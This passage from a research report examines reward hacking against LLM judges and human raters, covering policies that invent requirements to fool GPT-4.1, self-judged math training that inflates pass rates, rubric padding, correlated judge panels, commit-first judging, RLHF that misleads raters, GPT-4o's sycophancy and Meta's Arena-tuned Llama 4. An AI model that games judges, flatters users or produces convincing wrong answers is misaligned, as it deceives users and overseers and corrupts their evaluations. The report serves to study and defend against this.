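GPT-4.1, which had no part in training, also overrated the Llama policy. The team tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for length and formatting. It includes a second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

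| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

On creative writing, GPT-4.1 ranked both small policies above its own answers, so any self-preference it had was too weak to put its own answers first. The pairwise policy also made up extra requirements, attributed them to the user and met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and mark down the other answer for ignoring them. Without the adjustment for length and formatting, this policy won 99.2% of the creative writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts.

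The trick did not work equally well for every policy. Those trained from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, and the scoring-judge version of Llama was only average on hard prompts. In addition, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Arena-Hard can use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, which would have tested a model from another company, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

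### Similar agreement, opposite results

Before using the small judges for training, the team measured how well each one agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. The agreement score is 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The score did not predict what happened in training.

| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | falls |
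| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.72 | falls |
| 4B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.10 | falls |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.99 | falls |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | rises |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | rises |

Two of the judges had almost the same agreement, at 85.94 and 85.99, yet the gold score rose for policies trained with one and fell for those trained with the other. It also fell for policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, at 89.72.

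Agreement on fixed data is an average over answers that existing models wrote, but training pushes a policy toward whatever answers score highest, however rare they were at the start. Suppose a judge gives a 9 to a kind of worthless answer that models normally write once in 10,000 answers. A test of 738 answers has only about a 7% chance of including one. Once the policy produces that kind of answer in training, each update makes it more common, until it may account for most of what the policy writes.

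Judges can also lose accuracy without manipulation, when the answers they grade change. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on weaker models' answers to mathematics problems and tested them on stronger models' answers. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate on those answers.

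Other researchers have found the same mismatch between benchmark scores and training results:

- In one comparison in *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.
- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on that benchmark tended to train worse policies. Accuracy on prompts similar to the training prompts was a better guide.
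- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same policy with two judges whose scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. One policy kept improving and the other collapsed, although both training judges reported steadily rising rewards.

Lai and colleagues suggest that developers should check a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. On one benchmark, the judge behind the collapse gave reasons that didn't match the reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other judge. A judge might, for instance, prefer the right answer because it has bullet points. Its verdicts will be accurate as long as better answers tend to have bullet points, but a policy can learn to add bullet points without improving its answers.

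The measure also has a home-field problem, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro's own mismatch rate was 5.6%, the lowest of any model tested, compared with 37.9% for gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the Meta and Yale study.

### What the gold judge's reasoning passed on

The reasoning judges that seemed to work had learned from the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge that later graded the policies. The gold judge was therefore not an independent reference, and the training judges may have picked up its weaknesses as well as its skill at grading.

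The judges that never saw this reasoning also reasoned before scoring, but they learned only by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the gold judge's score. Policies trained against them earned high scores from their training judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b, just like policies trained against judges that didn't reason, so reasoning was evidently not enough on its own. Among the 4-billion-parameter judges, the two training methods produced almost the same agreement (85.94 and 85.10), so overall accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference.

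Imitating more of the reasoning had a larger effect. The team trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths from gpt-oss-120b. When the reasoning averaged 43 tokens (words or pieces of words), the policies' gold scores fell. With 200 tokens, the results were better but mixed. The gold scores rose strongly only with 982 tokens. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning length less well, because agreement also rose with length, from 79.88 to 89.34.

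Imitation may have both improved the small judges and made them share the gold judge's errors. A better judge has fewer weaknesses of its own, so the easy tricks stop working, leaving only those that also work on the gold judge. This would explain why the gold score took so long to rise, since the policies would have needed many more steps to find such a trick. In the additive model, λ would be close to 1 for judges that imitated the reasoning and much lower for the other small judges.

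The study can't confirm this account because it doesn't report how a policy trained against one small judge scores with the others. Those scores would show whether the trick works only on judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which supplied none of the reasoning used to train the small judges, so at least part of the weakness is more general.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) seems to contradict the first study. It compared judges that reason with judges that answer directly, in creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of stories. But in seven of eight settings, the policies trained by the direct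 judges reached a higher peak gold rating. Their average lead over all eight settings was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

In a separate experiment, the team trained policies with successive versions of one reasoning judge. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

The two studies disagree about whether reasoning judges make better trainers, but in both, the gold judge gave the best scores to policies trained by the small judges that worked most like it. In the Meta and Yale study, the gold judge reasoned at length, and the policies it scored highest were trained by judges that had learned its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that answered directly, and it gave the best scores to policies trained by small judges that also answered directly. Their reasoning judges had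 no gold reasoning to imitate, so they are comparable to the ones that failed in the Meta and Yale study.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that the gold judge and the direct judges may share preferences, but they did not test this. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, which could explain the result instead. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best outputs, it preferred those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to support either side. A high gold rating did not guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the top policy's stories began with the same line.

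### Rubrics given to judges

Giving a small judge rubrics did not stop policies trained against it from getting top marks from it and poor marks from gpt-oss-120b. The Meta and Yale team had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason. A rubric could leave a policy less room for manipulation, because the judge has to check specific points instead of forming a general impression. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 before the judge had any training, and from 87.82 to 89.72 after training.

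In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at where such gains come from. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results using the same rubrics as the training judges.

Every 25 training steps, the team listed the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, meaning that none of them found the item in the policy's answer. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one.

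These figures are probably too low, because an item is left off the list if even one panel member shares the training judge's mistake. Both judges also made nearly the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Typical mistakes were giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement and crediting a point that the answer only implied. A stronger judge with the same tendencies may therefore miss some of the inflation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, likewise warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

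Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric rewards, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores were still climbing. The method can suggest when to stop training, but it can't show whether the rubric rewards the right things.

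The rubric was itself a problem. The three-model panel compared medical answers from the untrained model with those from the policy trained by the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, it rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

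The likely reason is that the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on faults it should avoid, so adding material was usually the best way to gain points. Changing the judge doesn't remove this kind of bias if the new judge uses the same rubric.

A test with a different rubric may not remove the home-field advantage either. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the policy trained by the strong judge kept improving to the end, but about 76% of the weight in those rubrics also goes to things an answer should contain. The panel without rubrics could be wrong too if, for instance, it undervalues medical details that a patient needs. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have human experts compare the two sets of answers, so it remains unclear how much worse the trained policy was.

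## A model trained on its own verdicts about mathematics answers

In the previous experiments, the gold judge was a language model, and some policies learned to fool it. School mathematics allows a stricter check because each problem has one numerical answer that a program can compare with a key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used this check on a model that judged its own answers during training. The share of answers that the model accepted rose by 22 percentage points, while the share that were correct stayed the same.

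### Training on self-approved answers

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Training ran for two rounds, each with four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the key. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass.
3. Zhou paired passing answers with failing answers to the same problem.
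4. Direct preference optimisation made the passing answers more likely.

Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 new problems. A program compared each final answer with the key, which neither the policy nor the judge saw. Over three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

Accuracy was low because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and asked only for a final answer and a brief trace of the working. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason at length.

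The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before it. They were neatly laid out but had mistakes in the arithmetic. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from a similar experiment. A solution correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it with a score of 0.82.

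To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, Zhou ran a control with the same data and training method that instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key. In this comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. Training on the key raised accuracy by 0.03 and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than 0.01.

### How far the pass rate can drift from accuracy

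Two error rates determine the gap. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate, *g*, is the share of right answers that it rejects. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, then

pass rate = *a*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting *a* gives the gap:

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ag*

After training, accuracy was 0.202, the false-positive rate was 0.906 and the false-negative rate was about 0.035. The formula gives

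0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72

The gap measured over three runs was 0.735. The formula is exact for any single set of answers, so its result probably differs from the measured gap because the error rates and the average come from different sets of runs.

Most of this gap existed before training. The untrained model passed 72% of its own answers although only about 20% were right, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.65. Only the further rise of 0.22 is home-field advantage, and it accounts for all of the measured gain.

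The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy the limit is 0.80, and Zhou's policy came within 0.07 of it. A policy that is right 93% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.07, because only 7% of its answers are wrong.

Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, each judging itself, and tested them on 128 slightly easier problems. The last column is 1 minus the accuracy.

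| Parameters | Accuracy after training | Judge's pass rate | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4 billion | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8 billion | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| 14 billion | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The larger models were more accurate, which left less room for inflation, but their inflation came closer to its limit. It reached 76% of the limit for the smallest model and between 87% and 93% for the others. The limit shows where inflation is possible but does not predict how much will occur. It is highest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, and developers often have no answer key for those tasks.

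### Separate judges and written-out solutions

Zhou's main experiment was unusual because the model judged itself and the policy could hardly reason. Neither was true of Wang's experiments, in which two small Qwen2.5 policies wrote out full solutions to GSM8K problems and were trained by reinforcement learning against eight separate judges, in 12 pairings.

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, but held-out accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 on average in any of the 12 pairings. For example, when the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 0.69 to 0.90 while accuracy went from 0.61 to 0.59. Accuracy fell sharply with weaker judges. Against a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02, and the judge ended up accepting every answer.

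Wang also ran the control with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judges caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the key, so its flat accuracy may be due to the short training run instead.

Wang measured how far each judge's false-positive rate moved from its starting value toward 1, and it moved less for larger judges than for smaller ones from the same family. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate moved 37% of the way for the Qwen judge, 67% for the Llama judge and 85% for the OLMo judge. Zhou's table shows no such benefit, but there the larger judges were paired with larger policies.

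### Other judges accept many of the same errors

A developer could try to expose the inflation by having a different model grade the answers. Zhou gave the trained 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to several judges that were not used in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% (48% before training) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92% (76% before training) |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% |
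| Panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 55% in one run, 65% on average over three |

The training judge's false-positive rate rose by about 25 percentage points, Gemma's by 16 and Llama's by 9. In the additive model, λ would be about 0.64 for Gemma and 0.36 for Llama. A developer who used the Gemma judge as an outside check would still have measured nearly two-thirds of the false improvement.

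Wang found weaker transfer. Errors that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and errors that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges moved the Llama judge between 7% and 36% of the way toward accepting everything. Zhou's Llama judge moved 17% of the way by the same calculation, so the two studies roughly agree about Llama, and Gemma's result is the outlier.

Training against another family's judge only partly helped. When a Qwen policy trained on a Llama judge's verdicts, the final gap was 0.40. Much of that gap may have existed before training, because a judge that accepts 48% of wrong answers overstates the accuracy of such a weak policy by up to 0.38.

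### Why panels of judges fall short

Zhou's panel accepted an answer only when all three judges agreed, yet in one run it accepted 55% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have accepted 47%, the product of their false-positive rates. Correlated errors therefore explain only 8 percentage points of the panel's failure. Most of it came from the individual judges, each of which accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only 2 points.

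Zhou attributes both problems to judges' tendency to rate a finished answer by how plausible it looks. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any voting rule that counts acceptances in an answer's favour. Suppose three judges decide independently and each accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, so all three accept it 22% of the time. If training makes the answer more plausible and each judge's rate rises to 95%, all three accept it 86% of the time. This can happen even if the judges' errors on any given answer are uncorrelated, because the policy can raise all three acceptance rates at once.

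When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, but its accuracy did not change. The panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards, when it accepted right answers only about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted even more of the wrong answers, 56% before training and 85% afterwards. It belongs to the same family as one of the panel's members, so this test can't show how a judge from a fourth family would have done.

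Panels also add less than their size suggests when no policy is trying to please them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth. The judges' errors had an average correlation, φ (phi), of 0.391. For a panel of *k* judges, the equivalent number of independent votes is

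*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Choosing more accurate judges may not make a panel more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

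There is still a case for panels. A developer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel avoids the risk of picking a bad one. Its members may also have different weaknesses, as the metrics in the successful translation ensemble did. On programs that no one had yet optimised against a judge, Zhou's three code judges individually accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong ones, but only 16% of the wrong programs got past all three. That is more than twice the rate expected of independent judges, but clearly better than the best judge's 26%.

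Judges can share mistaken rejections as well as mistaken approvals. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. They set each judge to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, and the judges then rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. The training set contained only 12 such questions that the model had answered correctly, but the trained model stopped answering questions across the whole category, including ones it had never seen. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on it refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals they had known.

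Yue and Vance also found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually memorised it for that one question. Only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions, whereas Zhou's inflation appeared in full on new problems. The type of answer may explain the difference, since an error in a reply of a few words applies only to its own question, while a worked solution has a style that a model can reuse. Yue and Vance did find that a judge's preferences about form, such as for long answers, carried over to new questions.

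### A judge that answers before it compares

Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer if it was uncertain. The judge could already see that answer, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a 128-problem subset.

Other studies have found that judges have trouble ignoring what they have already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed a judge earlier scores and found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced their influence in the case it tested. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning behind them, mostly because it switched to accepting wrong answers that it had first rejected.

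The remedy that worked was commit-first judgement, in which the judge writes down its own answer before making any comparison and passes the policy's answer only if the two match. This cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer throughout. A Llama judge also improved greatly, with a false-positive rate of 0.035. Hiding the policy's answer completely gave almost the same result, with the judge accepting about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test.

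The improvement occurs because a wrong answer now passes only if the judge has made the same mistake on its own, so a convincing presentation no longer helps. If the judge works independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was even lower because a problem has many possible wrong answers, and two models seldom arrive at the same one. The judge with the careful instructions accepted wrong answers at ten times the limit, so it was not working independently.

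Zhou then used the version with the hidden answer as the training reward. Across three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on the same problems. The new reward stopped the score from rising without a real improvement, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics again stayed flat.

### Other models and other tasks

Zhou ran the same loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and the inflation seen with Qwen appeared in three of the runs. In those three, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no real change in accuracy. In the other two, it fell slightly, and the false-positive rate did not rise. The average increase in pass rate over all five runs was about 0.09. The inflated runs also produced longer answers, whereas the Qwen policy's accepted errors became shorter.

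When the reward came from Qwen3-4B solving the problems independently, none of the three Gemma runs showed inflation. This is weak evidence by itself, because two of the five ordinary runs also showed none. The false-positive rates are stronger evidence. In two inflated runs that Zhou rechecked, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it graded them directly, but at most 1% of the same answers when it solved the problems first. Some of this difference may come from extra room to reason, because direct grading was limited to 256 tokens, while independent solving was allowed 2,048 with reasoning switched on.

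Choosing among finished outputs can produce the same inflation without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote and judged 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and Zhou ran hidden tests on the programs. Picking the program the judge rated highest out of 16, instead of taking a single program, raised the share that passed the tests only from 0.27 to 0.29, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the test pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.588. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the gap was still 0.378.

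Small changes in the grading prompt could matter more than the choice of judge. A Llama judge's pass rate for programs selected from the same pool was 0.106 below the test results under a strict prompt and 0.722 above them under a lenient one. Judges can also approve code that could never run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a strong judge accepted about 60% of samples that were not valid code, while a weaker and generally stricter judge accepted about 30%.

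Committing first helped with code only when the judge could program well enough. It cut Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.378 to 0.227, and Qwen3-14B's gap was about the same, at 0.225. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel (2026, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*) tested the remedy with larger models and software that developers already use. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations required the judge to commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, much like the instruction that had failed in Zhou's test. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typo.

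In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python functions in 12 rounds, eight per round, and the two best from each round guided the next. Each function's score was the equally weighted average of its pass rate on visible tests and a grade from Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted a program as an evaluation failure if it scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

| Task | Standard judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
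|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parse a length of time | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the standard judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. On the duration task, the commit-first judge's own solution was wrong and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the final programs had exactly that pass rate but an average score of 0.99, which suggests that they had converged on the judge's mistake. Scores were not inflated on two other tasks because Sonnet 5 solved them correctly from the start.

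Gozel proposes measuring in advance whether a judge can solve the task, using checks that the judge never sees. Opus 4.8 failed all three attempts at the duration task, which is consistent with the failure there. It solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, yet committing first still worked perfectly in both runs. The solution on record for that task was correct, so the judge may have committed to a lucky answer. Three attempts are too few to tell, and a developer who relies on a single committed answer should check that answer as well as the judge's average success. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as a standard judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs, so a bigger model is not always the safer choice.

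### Where exact matching stops working

Zhou trained no models larger than 14 billion parameters. The successful remedy also needs a final answer that a program can match, which school mathematics problems have. For an essay, a summary or medical advice, a judge could commit to its own version and then receive a better one that looks nothing like it. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but has not tried this for open-ended writing.

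*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer helped a judge when only one answer was acceptable, but with summaries it led the judge to mark correct sentences as wrong. Even a key for short factual questions can mislead. On one of the three question sets that Yue and Vance used, grading by the answer key rejected more than a third of correct answers because they were worded differently. A Llama model trained on that key declined to answer 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before training.

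Yue and Vance offer an alternative without a judge. The untrained model answers each question 32 times, and if at least 20 of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the key. As with a commit-first judge, the grader's answer is fixed before training begins, so the policy can't influence it. On a 100-point scale, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained on the real key. They scored 3.4 points lower in the one case where the untrained model was often confidently wrong, and finding a better threshold for that case required some labelled answers.

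*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. For tasks where answers can't be matched against a reference, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* has two models argue against each other to convince a judge, which gives one model an incentive to point out errors that the other has made convincing.

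## Chatbots trained on human approval and tested by human approval

When a task has no answer key and LLM judges share one another's mistakes, developers usually have people judge the answers. But reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also relies on human judgment, because it trains a chatbot against a reward model built from people's ratings or comparisons of answers. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the chatbot can learn to produce it, and the people who test the finished chatbot may approve it too.

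### Raters with a few minutes per answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

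The team trained two policies for reading. One learned from a reward model trained on people's ratings of arguments on this task, and the other from a more general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it watched how people checked programs. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the team rewarded any program that passed the dataset's two simplest tests.

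New raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions. The false-positive rates below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

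| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Raters' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the gain in approval was home-field advantage. In the first case, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

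That case also had the smallest gain in approval, but the small gain understates the damage. Mistaken approvals raise the approval rate and mistaken rejections lower it, but both raise the error rate. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, a 6.0-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors mean that mistaken approvals grew by 10.8 points and mistaken rejections by 4.8.

Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Readers used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained.

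The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but was easier to recognise as wrong.

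The programming model learned to pass two simple tests. It had no access to the raters' tests, but those happened to be similar. The raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test reward but only 0.49 with true correctness, so the verdicts and the reward shared many errors.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards, so those rewards probably caused most of the inflation. Human approval rose only slightly or even fell despite this improvement, partly because the reading model was not rewarded for writing convincing arguments and raters often marked its answers as unsure.

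The models had 7 billion parameters, and the team did not test how the raters' skill or time affects the results. The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can mislead people who are trying to find errors, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in current chatbots.

### An update that users liked

ChatGPT users encountered a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

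Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pursuit of human approval that can exploit evaluators' quirks without improving the answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the behaviour, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

According to the second account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

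Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so the trial shared a signal with the training.

Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company chose to follow the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

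Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts
- sometimes offer new models to volunteers for direct feedback before launch
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training

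The sycophancy tests are the most direct remedy because they measure sycophancy itself, which users' approval can hide. The volunteers will help only if OpenAI asks them about more than whether they like the model. Long-term satisfaction may expose advice that users come to regret, but it is still a form of approval.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the home-field advantage here, because the company published no scores from the trial or the offline tests. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and several parts of the model changed at once, so the accounts are stronger evidence that the user trial failed to detect the problem than that the new reward signal caused it.

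### A Llama 4 version made for voters

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, applies the same kind of test in public. It converts users' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

The published scores work like chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

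In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta's announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers then discovered this was not the version Meta had released. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

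The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version of Llama 4 wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. That version fell from second to fifth place when LMArena turned on "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The standard version later ranked 32nd.

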